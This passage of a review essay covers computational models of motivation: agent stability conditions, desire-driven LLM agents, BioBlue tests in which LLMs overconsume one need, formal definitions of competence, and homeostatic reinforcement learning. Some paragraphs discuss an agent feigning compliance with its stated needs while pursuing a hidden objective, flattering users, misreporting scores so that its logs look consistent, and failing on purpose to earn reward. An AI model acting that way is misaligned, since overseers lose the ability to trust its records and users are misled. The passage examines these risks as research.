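Here x and y are any two states, d is the distance between them, and ε is a small allowance. If two copies of an agent receive the same inputs but start a distance of 1 apart, with c = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, they are at most 0.82 apart after one cycle and about 0.2 apart after ten, and the bound approaches 0.1. A brief disturbance therefore can't grow into a large, lasting change in motivation. But the condition doesn't ensure that the motivation is good, since an agent can also settle on bad priorities.

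*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) applies a similar condition to agents that can rewrite their own goals. If an agent can also rewrite the rule that keeps its goals stable, the rule must limit its own drift too, and the paper's argument assumes that no opposing force is too strong.

The conversational agent is designed to stay stable by changing slowly. At the end of each cycle, the governor moves the state a fraction α of the way to its new value. Two "overgoals" set α. Individuation favours continuity and lowers it, while transcendence favours growth and raises it. But slow change does not guarantee that the condition holds. If the other nine stages double any difference between two states and α is 0.16, the difference still grows by 16% per cycle.

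Mikeda and Goertzel say they have not yet completed the mathematical link between their scoring rule and MetaMo's guarantee. The link looks hard to prove because a tiny change in scores can change which act is chosen, and a different act can lead to a very different reply from the user. The geometric mean can also magnify small differences. If one of two considerations is 1 and the other rises from 0 to 0.01, their geometric mean rises from 0 to 0.1.

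They describe their paper as a partly formalised design, not a complete working system, and they report no experiments. *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, a short notice from the MetaMo project, points to public code but gives no test results. The architecture passes part of the program test because its structure is explicit enough to start coding. But an implementer would have to repair the urge formula and invent the estimates that the rest of the architecture depends on.

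### Desire-Driven Autonomy

*Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler design that has already been run. Its agent, D2A, is built on the language model Llama 3.1 70B and has eleven desires, including hunger and the wish for company, each scored from 0 to 10. The agent has no assigned task and picks activities that should satisfy its desires. After each activity, the language model updates the scores. The program then turns the scores into sentences and gives them to the model before its next choice.

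Wang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to compare D2A's activities with those of three other agents: ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action; LLMob, which imitates people's daily movements; and BabyAGI, which works from a list of tasks. GPT-4o generally rated D2A's activities as more human-like than those of each of the other agents.

D2A did well on a behaviour test judged by GPT-4o, but it is less clear that its need scores were responsible, because the other agents never saw them. A prompt that mentions eating, resting and seeing friends might make a simulated day more lifelike even if the numbers beside those words were random. Giving D2A false scores would help settle this. If an agent that has just eaten goes back to the kitchen when its score indicates that it is starving, the score is affecting its behaviour.

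*CitySim* (2025) similarly does not isolate the effect of needs. Its simulated residents had needs for food, energy, safety and company, but they also had feelings, beliefs about places and long-term goals. GPT-4o rated their behaviour as more human-like than that of the baseline agents, some of which took implausibly long breakfasts. For each baseline, the comparison used 20,000 outputs covering daily activities, dialogue, travel choices and reactions to events.

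Later designs vary the source of motivation. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes an agent, CVA, that selects its actions using a "value verifier" trained on human data. This could replace some hand-set weights with evidence about people, but researchers would still need to test the verifier's influence separately from the language model's existing tendencies.

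### Keeping two needs in balance

Judges who look for human-like behaviour may miss an agent's failure to regulate its needs. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, designed tests for this problem in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024). The tests use gridworlds, simple maps on which agents move from square to square. They check whether an agent takes too much of something it needs only in moderation, pursues one objective at the expense of others, or uses up a resource it shares with other agents.

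*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map and kept the problem of regulating needs. It tested two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten trials of 100 steps on each task. In the version with two needs, the model reads how far each need is from its target, chooses how much to consume for each, and then reads its rewards. Random fluctuations also move both needs up and down. Consuming too much lowers the reward, and the model can always choose to consume nothing.

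Both models could usually regulate one need. With two needs, they often started well but then consumed far too much for one of them. The table shows part of a GPT-4o mini trial in which need B was already far above its target.

| Step | Consumed for A | Consumed for B | A relative to target | B relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 5 | 0 | +1 | +287 |
| 29 | 0 | 10 | −2 | +298 |
| 30 | 3 | 0 | +4 | +301 |
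| 31 | 0 | 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 32 | 0 | 20 | +10 | +327 |
| 33 | 0 | 25 | +7 | +354 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | +3 | +10,978 |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose interpret such runs as a return to maximising a single objective without limit while neglecting the other. In this excerpt, though, the model seems to have still regulated A but not responded to the excess in B. It consumed for A whenever A had fallen below its target, and otherwise consumed for B. In the other two runaway trials that they print, A also stayed within 12 units of its target at every step shown. In a later post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta soften the claim and say that the models only sometimes neglected a need.

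A related task had no upper limits but gave diminishing returns, so the best strategy was to divide ten units per step fairly evenly between two objectives. Claude 3.5 Haiku had kept the two almost equal after seven steps, at 149 and 151. It then began to favour the first objective, put all ten units into it from step 11 onwards, and finished with 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped a lot, but GPT-4o mini still finished one trial where it was told this with 125 and 1,105.

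One possible cause is that training teaches models to add up their objectives. With a plain sum, 100 units of one objective and none of another score the same as 50 of each. If the total instead adds the square roots of the amounts, the even split scores about 14 and the uneven one scores 10. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers train language models on something closer to the plain sum, but their experiment did not examine training.

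A second explanation is that a model copies the pattern of its own recent actions. The sequence 10, 15, 20, 25 in the table looks much more like a continued pattern than a response to need B. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours this explanation but leaves open why the problem appears only with several objectives, even though a model with one need also has a history to copy.

It is hard to say how common these failures are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples and raw data but no overall failure rates. In some trials the models succeeded to the end. They also report that models rarely recovered, but this is partly because no action in the task could lower a need that was too high. The best a model could do was stop consuming and wait for random fluctuations to bring it down.

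More recent evidence suggests that past actions still influence stronger models. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents in a simulated stock market were told to pursue a goal such as profit. Recent models generally kept to their goal under pressure better than older ones, but many drifted when they took over from a weaker agent and read the record of its actions. Stating the goal more explicitly helped some families of models and not others. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at switching to a new goal when the record showed that it had earlier pursued the opposite one. The experiment supports the copying explanation, but it doesn't show whether newer models would pass Pihlakas's tests, because these agents had assigned goals and no needs to regulate.

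### Whether the need state is in control

Mikeda and Goertzel object that D2A's desires are text in a prompt, with no persistent shortfall behind them. This is partly unfair, since D2A keeps its scores from one step to the next, and text in a prompt can strongly affect a language model. Their better point is that D2A leaves the choice to the language model, which reads the scores, decides what to do about them and then updates them. In the conversational architecture, code computes the urges and selects the act, so the needs limit what the agent can do even if the language model would have chosen differently.

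The *BioBlue* results support moving the choice into code. The models could read exactly how far above target they were and still consumed more. A one-line program that consumes only the amount needed to reach the target would avoid the runaway consumption in the table.

That program works because the simulator measures the needs exactly. Nobody has a comparable way to measure affiliation or nurturing in a conversation, so the agent has to estimate them from the user's words, and the obvious tool for this is the language model. The model may also supply the considerations and discouragements. It will probably write the reply too, so when the agent selects the act "empathise", the model could write something comforting or something flattering.

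Mikeda and Goertzel worry that a system might learn to simulate compliance with its official needs while pursuing a hidden objective. They say the design should therefore stay open to inspection at several levels, with records of the agent's states, actions and confidence, and of the limits that the governor imposes. Such records would make some problems easier to find. For example, an auditor could see that the agent kept choosing to flatter users when its need for competence was low.

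But the records are only as reliable as the numbers in them. Suppose a language model should rate an act at 0.9 and 0.4 but reports 0.9 and 0.9. The act's score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the code correctly selects it, and the log is consistent. An auditor would need evidence from outside the model to notice the error, such as whether users felt better a week later. A user's immediate rating would be a poor substitute, because people may rate flattery highly.

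The intervention test could show how much the need state controls the agent's behavior. An experimenter could raise the recorded need for nurturing, leave the conversation unchanged, and check whether the agent's choice of act and its wording change as the formulas predict. If the act's label changes but the reply stays the same, the need variables do not control what the user reads.

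## The need for competence: one phrase, several programs

Psi theory and the programs based on it give an agent a need for competence, but each programmer had to decide what competence was. Volkmer and Alsabah's choice led their agents to attack their neighbours. A precise definition from psychology might have prevented this. The obvious source is self-determination theory, in which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan propose that people have basic needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (close ties to others).

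The theory has plenty of evidence, since interventions that support these needs tend to improve learning, enjoyment and well-being. But Deci and Ryan state it almost entirely in words, and those words fit several programs that behave quite differently.

### The black-box critique

Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, argue that motives such as the need for competence are black boxes. When people explore without being paid to, study a subject for years or look for positive feedback, psychologists attribute the behaviour to a need for competence. The phrase names a tendency that these behaviours share, but does not explain what produces it.

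Murayama and Jach call this the problem of the motivational homunculus, a little person inside the head. To explain why someone acts, a psychologist posits an inner source of motivated action. That source needs its own explanation, and positing another source behind it only repeats the problem. Their main worry is that "people explore because they need competence" sounds like a complete answer, so researchers may stop looking for the mechanism.

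Positing a need for competence is informative because it yields predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Someone who posits the need after watching people solve puzzles can predict, for example, that the same people will also seek feedback on their work. Murayama and Jach do not make the older complaint that such explanations are circular because they explain exploring by a motive to explore. The problem is that the need itself is left unexplained.

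Murayama and Jach suspect that motives such as the need for competence seem convincing because they resemble hunger. "She ate because she was hungry" is a good explanation partly because researchers know a lot about the shortage of nutrients behind hunger. "She practised because she needed competence" has the same form, but nobody has found a comparable shortage. Murayama and Jach accept that this is a difference of degree and that hunger is not perfectly understood either.

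Without a mechanism, it is also hard to say where one motive ends and another begins. Suppose researchers want to know whether satisfying the need for competence raises marks in mathematics. They could hold self-esteem constant, in case it affects both. But if self-esteem is part of competence, holding it constant removes some of the effect they want to measure. The choice depends on what the word "competence" covers, which more data will not settle.

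### Information as a reward

Murayama and Jach's proposed replacement is a loop in which information acts as a reward:

1. The agent notices a gap in its knowledge.
2. It estimates how rewarding the missing information would be.
3. If the estimate is high enough, it looks for the information.
4. Finding the information is rewarding, which raises the value of similar information in future.
5. The new knowledge exposes further gaps, and the loop starts again.

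No step in this loop represents competence, yet an agent that ran it would seem to want to master its surroundings. The loop also gives separate causes for two behaviours that the term "need for competence" covers. The agent explores because it expects information to be rewarding, and it stays interested over time because learning exposes new gaps in its knowledge.

As it stands, the loop would fail the program test because it doesn't specify how an agent notices a gap or calculates the value of filling one. Possible measures of that value include novelty, uncertainty and how much new information changes the agent's beliefs, and these can favour different actions. Murayama and Jach acknowledge that their framework is underspecified and offer it as an example of the kind of theory they want.

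They also warn that writing an equation does not guarantee an explanation. A modeller can always add a bonus for whatever behaviour needs explaining. Volkmer and Alsabah's hand-set competence reward for attacks is close to such a bonus.

### What the definition covers

In *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling*, Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) examined the definitions of competence in Deci and Ryan's main books. They found at least three meanings. An earlier version of their analysis, from 2024, also included a fourth, skill use:

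- Effectance is seeing that one's actions have consequences, including unintended ones.
- Skill use is having a chance to use a skill, or noticing that one is using it.
- Task performance is doing well at something one set out to do, perhaps only if it takes some skill.
- Capacity growth is seeing one's skills become stronger or more numerous.

These facets often occur together, but each can occur without the others. A video game that answers every button press with sparks and noise gives players a sense of effectance even if they are playing badly. Players of very difficult games may die over and over while noticing that they are getting better, so they experience growth despite performing poorly. Someone who wins easily every time is performing well but not growing.

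The questionnaires that psychologists use to measure competence cover some facets more than others. Most of the items that Deterding and colleagues looked at are about performance, such as whether the respondent is good at an activity. Only one is about learning new skills, and none is clearly about whether the respondent's actions have visible effects. Researchers could therefore conclude that an intervention failed to increase competence when it had increased a facet that the questionnaire didn't measure.

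### A formula for each facet

*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) matches the four facets to formulas for intrinsic rewards from machine learning. An agent computes these rewards from its own observations and records rather than from success at a task an engineer has set. Engineers have used such rewards to train simulated robots and game-playing agents, so these versions of competence pass the program test.

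**Effectance.** A method called RIDE rewards an agent for changing what it observes:

reward = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

Here s is the situation before the action and s′ is the situation after it. The function φ turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the double bars denote the distance between two such lists. The agent learns φ in a way that favours features it can control, so leaves blowing past a window should produce little reward. N(s′) is the number of times the agent has been in the new situation, so the reward for the same effect shrinks with repetition.

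**Skill use.** In a method called DIAYN, the agent has a fixed number of skills, and a classifier tries to tell from the current situation which one is in use:

reward = log q(g | s′)

The term q(g | s′) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the skill g that the agent is using. The reward reaches its maximum of 0 when the classifier is certain and correct, and becomes more negative as this probability falls. The agent therefore learns skills that are easy to tell apart. Simulated bodies trained this way have learned to run, hop and do flips, although the formula has no term for movement.

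**Task performance.** A method called RIG has the agent set itself a goal g, in the form of a situation it would like to observe, and rewards it for getting close:

reward = −‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖

The reward is 0 when the agent reaches its goal and negative otherwise. The full version can also weight some features of the situation more than others.

**Capacity growth.** Lintunen and colleagues formalise growth in the strength of a skill as learning progress, the rate at which performance changes. In its simplest form this is

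learning progress = recent success rate − earlier success rate

If a robot succeeds in 4 of 20 attempts at stacking blocks and then in 7 of the next 20, its success rate rises from 0.20 to 0.35, so its learning progress is 0.15.

Increasing the number of skills requires something else. Lintunen and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a skill the first time it observes each "salient" event, and then earns more reward for reaching that event the less it expected to. The agent cannot work out which events are salient; the programmers supplied a list, which included a light turning on and a bell ringing.

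### A mastered skill in a familiar room

Suppose a robot with ten skills is in a room it knows well. It presses the light switch, as it has done hundreds of times, and the lamp comes on. This example uses made-up numbers to show how differently the formulas treat the same event.

Under the effectance formula, the robot's reward becomes very small after many visits to the lit room. If the lamp changes the observation by a distance of 1, the reward is 1 for the first press and 1/√400, or 0.05, by the 400th visit.

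Under the skill-use formula, the robot earns close to the maximum, and repetition doesn't change the reward. Another of its skills sometimes ends with the lamp on, so the classifier assigns only 90% probability to the skill in use. The reward is log 0.9, or −0.11, whereas assigning equal probability to ten skills would give −2.3.

The task-performance formula gives the robot a reward of 0, the highest possible, because its goal was to have the lamp on and the lamp is on. The learning-progress formula also gives 0, but there it means the robot has not improved, since it succeeded in all of its last 20 attempts and all 20 before that.

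The robot can now do one of four things. The table shows the score it expects from each.

| Next activity | Effectance | Skill use | Task performance | Capacity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the switch again | 0.05 | −0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a cupboard for the first time | 1.00 | −1.20 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Spin on the spot | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Practise stacking blocks | 0.10 | −0.51 | −0.30 | 0.15 |

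If the robot picks the option with the highest score, the effectance version opens the cupboard because doing so has a large, new effect. The skill-use version spins because the classifier recognises spinning most reliably. The task-performance version goes back to the switch because it is certain to succeed in pressing it, and the capacity-growth version practises with the blocks. A psychologist could describe any of these robots as having a need for competence.

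Picking the highest score is an extra assumption, because a reward formula does not determine how an agent chooses its next goal. DIAYN as its developers built it picks skills at random with equal probability, and RIG draws goals that resemble situations the agent has already seen. A system called CURIOUS, which learned to move cubes with a simulated robot arm, does use learning progress to choose. It picks activity i with probability

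ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / Σ|LP|

where N is the number of activities, LP is learning progress and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that keeps some of the choice random. With ε at 0.2, the robot in the example would practise with the blocks 85% of the time and do each of the other activities 5% of the time. It needs this randomness to discover the cupboard, since it can't have made progress at something it has never tried.

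The vertical bars mean that CURIOUS treats getting worse like getting better, so it returns to skills it is forgetting. This is sensible for choosing what to practise, but it would be risky as a reward, because an agent could earn it by failing on purpose at something it does well.

Even a single facet can be programmed in ways that produce different behavior. The psychologist Robert White, who introduced effectance in 1959, thought that the motive fades once a situation offers nothing new, and RIDE's division by √N reproduces this. Recent texts on self-determination theory do not require novelty, so a program based on them could omit the division. The switch would then earn 1 on every press, as much as the cupboard, and the robot could flick it forever.

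The four programs may not all be distinct, however. Lintunen and colleagues point out that learning progress can also represent parts of two other facets: finding a good opportunity to use a skill, and performing at a level that takes skill. They see this as some support for treating competence as a single need. But they could not find a clear formal relationship between effectance, simple success at a task and growth in the number of skills.

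The formulas also reveal abilities that the verbal theory assumes. An agent that seeks effectance has to distinguish changes it caused from changes that would have happened anyway. An agent that seeks growth has to record its past performance and identify which skill each attempt belongs to. The agent's builder has to supply these abilities before the reward can work.

### Easy success and hard challenges

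Choosing between the facets matters for the theory as well as for robots. Self-determination theory holds that intrinsically motivated people seek an "optimal challenge", neither too easy nor too hard. Deci and Ryan suggested in their 1985 book that such people prefer tasks at which they have less than an even chance of success, but in their 2017 book that people should succeed at most of what they try.

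Deterding and colleagues used a small model to show why this is hard to pin down. Let s(t) be a person's success at attempt t, from 0 to 1. If competence means performance, satisfaction is s(t). If it means growth, satisfaction is s(t) − s(t − 1). They combined these definitions with a standard learning curve, which can be written for success as

s(t) = 1 − (1 − s(0)) × 2 / (1 + e^(0.2t))

Under the performance definition, a person who succeeds completely at the first attempt gets the maximum satisfaction of 1 every time, so no harder task can be more satisfying. Under the growth definition, the same person gets none. Someone who starts at 0.5 gains about 0.05 from the first repetition, and someone who starts at 0.1 gains about 0.09. These gains shrink with practice. By the fifteenth repetition, the person who started at 0.5 gains only 0.01 and would get more satisfaction from switching to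 a new task of the same difficulty.

A person who wants performance should therefore choose the easiest task available, and a person who wants growth should choose the hardest one they can learn. The second prediction depends on the model's assumption that people learn hard and easy tasks at the same rate. In practice, a beginning pianist may learn more from a simple tune than from a concerto.

Each definition fits some of the evidence about people. People tend to report feeling more competent as tasks get easier, which fits the performance definition. Yet they often choose very hard games and keep playing after many failures, which fits the growth definition better. Deterding and colleagues think researchers may have overlooked the conflict because questionnaires mostly measured performance, while early experiments on challenge looked at which tasks people chose and how long they kept at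 them.

The two may also operate together. Deterding and colleagues cite a study by Ten and colleagues in which people freely chose between tasks in an online game. The model that best fitted their choices combined performance, growth and the reduction of uncertainty. This is closer to a proper behaviour test than most of the evidence for MicroPsi, because Ten and colleagues compared rival formulas on the same human choices. The result also suggests that an engineer who wants a humanlike need for competence may have to combine several formulas and find weights for them.

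### Whether psychologists had already opened the box

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 25 commentaries alongside Murayama and Jach's article. Several commentators objected that motivation researchers have specified mechanisms for decades. Michael Richter and Guido Gendolla pointed to John Atkinson's 1957 model of risk-taking, in which the pull of a task is roughly

motive to succeed × P × (1 − P)

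where P is the perceived chance of success. The factor 1 − P is there because succeeding at a hard task is worth more. The pull is strongest when P is 0.5. Jutta Heckhausen and Falko Rheinberg added that the theory also covers differences between people. Those who mainly hope for success are drawn to medium difficulty, where the result tells them most about their ability, and those who mainly fear failure find it threatening for the same reason.

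Murayama and Jach reply that Atkinson's theory is mathematically clear but does not describe how people arrive at P or how it changes with experience. An engineer could write the theory's multiplication in one line of code, but would still need a way to estimate P. CURIOUS estimates P by calculating its success rate from a list of recent successes and failures.

A different objection, from Brendan Schuetze and Luke Rutten, is that Murayama and Jach "trade one black box for another", because a reward for knowledge needs explaining as much as a need for competence does. Kennon Sheldon and Richard Ryan, the co-founder of self-determination theory, made a similar point about the first step of the loop, arguing that a person who doesn't want to know something will not notice or care that they don't know it.

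Murayama and Jach largely concede this and say that researchers should keep unpacking. For someone writing a program, though, the regress ends once every remaining term is something the agent can calculate. An agent can calculate a count of visits or a difference between two success rates, but it can't calculate "reward for knowledge" until that phrase is unpacked further. The programmer doesn't need to know why evolution would have built such a quantity into people, although that is still a good question.

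### Whether motives are causes

Murayama and Jach also claim that high-level motives do not directly cause behaviour. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino disputes this in *Motivational constructs* (2025), starting from the view that A causes B if changing A is an effective way to change B. Changing someone's thirst changes how much they drink, and changing their need for competence changes how much they explore. On this view, both are causes, even though some lower-level process produces the behaviour.

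Scarantino adds that the opposite view would rule out too many causes. If a motive has no causal power because a computation underlies it, then the computation should have none either, because neurons underlie it, and the same reasoning applies at every level down to subatomic physics.

In their response, Murayama and Jach compare motives to useful fictions such as the equator or the average person, which help people predict and explain things but don't cause anything. They also argue that experiments show less than they seem to. An experiment can show that training teachers to give students more choice improves results, but it is much harder to show that the training worked by satisfying a need for autonomy.

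Scarantino's argument about lower levels seems right, and the comparison with the equator does not answer it. The point about experiments is stronger, as the formulas show. In a Psi agent, competence is a stored number, and it is a cause in Scarantino's sense because a programmer can change what the agent does by overwriting it. A RIDE agent has no such number. Someone who wanted to strengthen its need for competence could reset its visit counts, which would send it back to familiar places, or alter φ, which would change what it counts as an effect. An experimenter who proposes to change the need for competence therefore has to specify which of these changes is meant.

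Scarantino partly agrees. He thinks the real problem with the need for competence is that it covers too many different things, since psychologists use it to explain both a student trying out different degree subjects and a rat exploring a maze.

### Computational detail without neurons

The need for competence lacks computational detail. Murayama and Jach ask for an account of mental processes at Marr's algorithmic level, not a model of neurons. Lintunen and colleagues don't ask for one either, and they found working formulas for the facets of competence without using any neural data.

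Three of the commentators, Franz Wurm, Ineke van der Ham and Judith Schomaker, argued that researchers should test proposed algorithms against neural measurements, because an algorithm can reproduce behaviour without being the one the brain uses. But they accepted that an algorithm alone may be enough for a robotics engineer. Murayama and Jach agreed that neural data can narrow down the theories, but worried about adding complexity to an already hard problem.

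Deterding and colleagues mention a finding that two brain regions are active during tasks that satisfy curiosity and competence. The location of this activity does not show whether it follows success or improvement. A more useful experiment would record the activity while someone repeats a task they have already mastered. The activity should stay high if it follows success and disappear if it follows improvement. Researchers could also learn a good deal without recording brain activity, by letting people master a task and then watching what they choose to do next.

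## Homeostatic reinforcement learning: reward as a return to balance

Hunger, unlike the need for competence, comes from a known shortage, and Keramati and Gutkin's model calculates reward from such shortages. A few lines of algebra then determine how rewarding a meal is, when the agent should stop eating, and whether thirst makes food less attractive.

### The drive equation

Keramati and Gutkin represent the body as a list of numbers, one for each regulated variable, such as blood sugar, temperature or water. If variable i has the value hᵢ and the set point hᵢ*, the drive is

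D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The modeller chooses the exponents n and m. The reward for a meal, or any other outcome, is the fall in drive:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

The simplest useful version has a single need, with n = 2 and m = 1, so the drive is the square of the deficit. If the deficit is d and the food is worth K units, then

reward = d² − (d − K)² = K × (2d − K)

The table shows the reward for food worth 2 units.

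| Deficit before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | −2 |

If an agent is 1 unit short, the food leaves it 1 unit over, which is just as far from the set point, so eating earns no reward. Rewards also shrink within a meal. If the agent starts with a deficit of 4 and eats one unit at a time, the units earn 7, 5, 3 and 1. A fifth unit earns −1, so the programmer doesn't need a separate rule for fullness.

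When the portion is small compared with the deficit, the reward is close to 2dK, or twice the deficit times the portion size. Several older models multiply deficit and portion size directly, and the experiments in which hunger amplified the taste of sugar in flies fit both versions. Large portions would distinguish them, because under multiplication reward keeps growing with portion size, while under drive reduction it peaks when the portion equals the deficit and turns negative when the portion is more than twice the deficit.

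### Why collecting reward restores balance

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an agent that maximises discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviations from the set point. The proof is short. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drive after each step. The total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after the first appears twice, once as a cost and once, a step later, as a gain that counts slightly less. Collecting the terms gives

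D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so it can raise its total only by shrinking the sum in the second bracket, which is its discounted future deviation.

Suppose one agent's deficit goes from 4 to 2 to 0, while another's goes from 4 to 5 to 2 to 0. If reward is the drop in the squared deficit at each step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the first agent earns a total of 15.6 and the second earns 13.14. Without discounting, both would earn 16.

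The proof compares paths that start in the same state and end at the set point. It also requires the agent's estimate of what it has eaten to be right on average, a condition that saccharin violates. Even when these conditions hold, the incentive to take the better path can be weak. At γ = 0.99, a common setting in deep learning, the gap between the two agents shrinks from 2.46 to 0.25. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which a particular learning algorithm may not find.

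### Findings built into the equation

Keramati and Gutkin chose exponents with n > m > 1 so that the model would show four effects known from animals:

1. Larger portions are more rewarding, as long as the animal is still below its set point.
2. Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.
3. One need suppresses others. Hunger, for example, inhibits sexual behaviour.
4. Animals prefer a safe option to a risky one with the same average payoff.

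These effects therefore helped to set the model's form and are weak evidence for it. They are also less independent than they look. The first follows from any drive that grows with the deviation, and the second and fourth both follow from a drive that grows faster as the deviation increases. For example, if the drive is the squared deviation and the deficit is 4, receiving 2 units for certain gives a reward of 12, while a coin toss between 4 units and nothing gives an average reward of 8.

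If n and m are equal, this acceleration disappears for a single need. Food that reduces the deficit by 2 units then gives a reward of 2, whether the deficit starts at 4 or 2. So drive reduction alone doesn't imply that hunger makes food more rewarding.

Suppression between needs depends on m. The table compares two versions of the equation for an agent with a food deficit of 4 that eats 2 units.

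| Water deficit | Reward for food, n = 2 and m = 1 | Reward for food, n = 4 and m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 12 | 6.1 |

The two versions are identical when the agent has only one need, because the square root of d⁴ is d². With two needs, thirst halves the reward for food in one version and has no effect in the other. A researcher therefore could not distinguish them by studying hunger alone, and would have to measure how hard animals work for food at several levels of thirst.

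### Findings the model reproduces

The model's account of anticipation is better evidence, because the exponents were not chosen to fit it. In an experiment with rats, researchers gave a signal before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal.

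Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent could respond to the signal by warming itself or by doing nothing. Warming early pushed its temperature slightly too high but prevented a larger drop later, so the agent learned to do it. When the ethanol stopped, the agent overheated, as the rats had. The programmers supplied the warming response, and the agent learned when to use it. The model also predicts that an animal could learn to press a lever for heat after a signal that cold is coming, which a theory of purely reflexive anticipation would not predict.

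The model also reproduces some details of the experiments with feeding tubes. Thirsty animals that received water by mouth pecked a key more and more often, then slowed down. In the model, pecking speeds up because the agent learns that the key delivers water, then slows because its water deficit shrinks. For both the animals and the simulated agents, total water intake did not depend on how much came through the tube.

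To account for overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food. If the model uses squared deviation from the set point, this is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the number of units each portion provides. If T is 4 and K is 2, the agent behaves as though its set point were 1 unit higher. The bonus describes overeating but explains little until someone can measure T independently.

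*Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (Berto, Costa and colleagues, 2023) gave simulated robots a similar bonus. Each place where they could recharge also had a fixed "pleasure" value. Pleasure mainly changed the behaviour of robots that used energy slowly, and the robots ignored it when their survival was at risk.

### A simulated animal that balances its diet

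Naoto Yoshida has built many of the agents that combine the drive equation with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns what to do. Yoshida and colleagues list versions that work from images, versions that control a body's joints directly, and one that operates in the real world. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) treats time as continuous instead of dividing it into steps.

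In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, the agent is a simulated animal with four legs and eight joints. It needs two nutrients, red and blue. Each falls by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball of food raises one of them by 0.1. The animal dies if either nutrient strays more than 1 unit from its set point. A step lasts 0.05 seconds, so an animal that starts in balance and never eats dies after about five and a half minutes. To stay in balance, it has to find a ball of each colour about every 33 seconds.

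The reward is 100 times the fall in squared deviation, minus small penalties for tilting the body and using force. It has no term for walking. The animal learned to walk because it had to reach the food.

The researchers then tested how the trained animals coped with a poor diet. Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of red and blue, but its only food contains twice as much red as blue. It cannot eat the right amount of both, and biologists have described three ways animals compromise.

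| Pattern | Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | Get as near as possible to the target | 12 | 6 |
| Equal distance | Make the excess of red equal the shortage of blue | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| No interaction | Eat enough blue and ignore red | 20 | 10 |

The simulated animals reproduced all three patterns, which biologists had observed in locusts. But the reward function was the same every time, and the patterns differed because the researchers wrote a different metabolism for each animal. The equal-distance animals, for example, converted a surplus of one nutrient into the one they lacked.

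The researchers could also shift an animal from the first pattern towards the third by making blue up to 16 times as important as red. A record of what an animal eats would therefore not show whether its metabolism or its priorities are unusual. A designer needs to specify both, and measuring the animal's physiology would help to tell them apart.

Some of the closest-distance animals ate more of the red nutrient than the theory predicted. The researchers suggest that during training the animals had learned to go to blue balls when they were low on the blue nutrient. In the test, every ball contained the same mixture, so an animal that went for a blue ball could get mostly red nutrient. If that is right, the animals had partly learned to collect blue balls rather than to restore their blue nutrient level.

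### Sharing food

Keramati and Gutkin say their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulatory system, and they leave social rewards as a future challenge. Yoshida and Man (2025) asked in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* whether agents that regulate only their own bodies would help each other.

In their simplest simulation, one agent has food and its partner has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. At each step, the first agent can eat or pass food to its partner. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

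The first agent learned to pass food only when Yoshida and Man added its partner's drive to its own:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The drive function gives a value of about 0.05 for high energy and 3.0 for low energy. Suppose the first agent has high energy and its partner has low energy. If the agent passes food instead of eating, it has a 10% risk of falling to low energy itself, which is an expected loss of about 0.29 in reward. Feeding the partner earns the agent about 1.47 if the extra term is included and nothing otherwise.

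Seeing the partner's need made no difference unless the agent's own drive depended on that need. The table shows how long both agents survived in a larger version, in which the agent had to carry the food to its partner. The agent had to infer the partner's need from an outward "expression", a list of five numbers. It used its own states to learn how to read these expressions, which worked because both agents produced them in the same way.

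| What the agent had | Steps survived, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Information about the partner's need | 342 ± 36 |
| A share in the partner's drive | 2,147 ± 558 |
| Both | 2,812 ± 368 |

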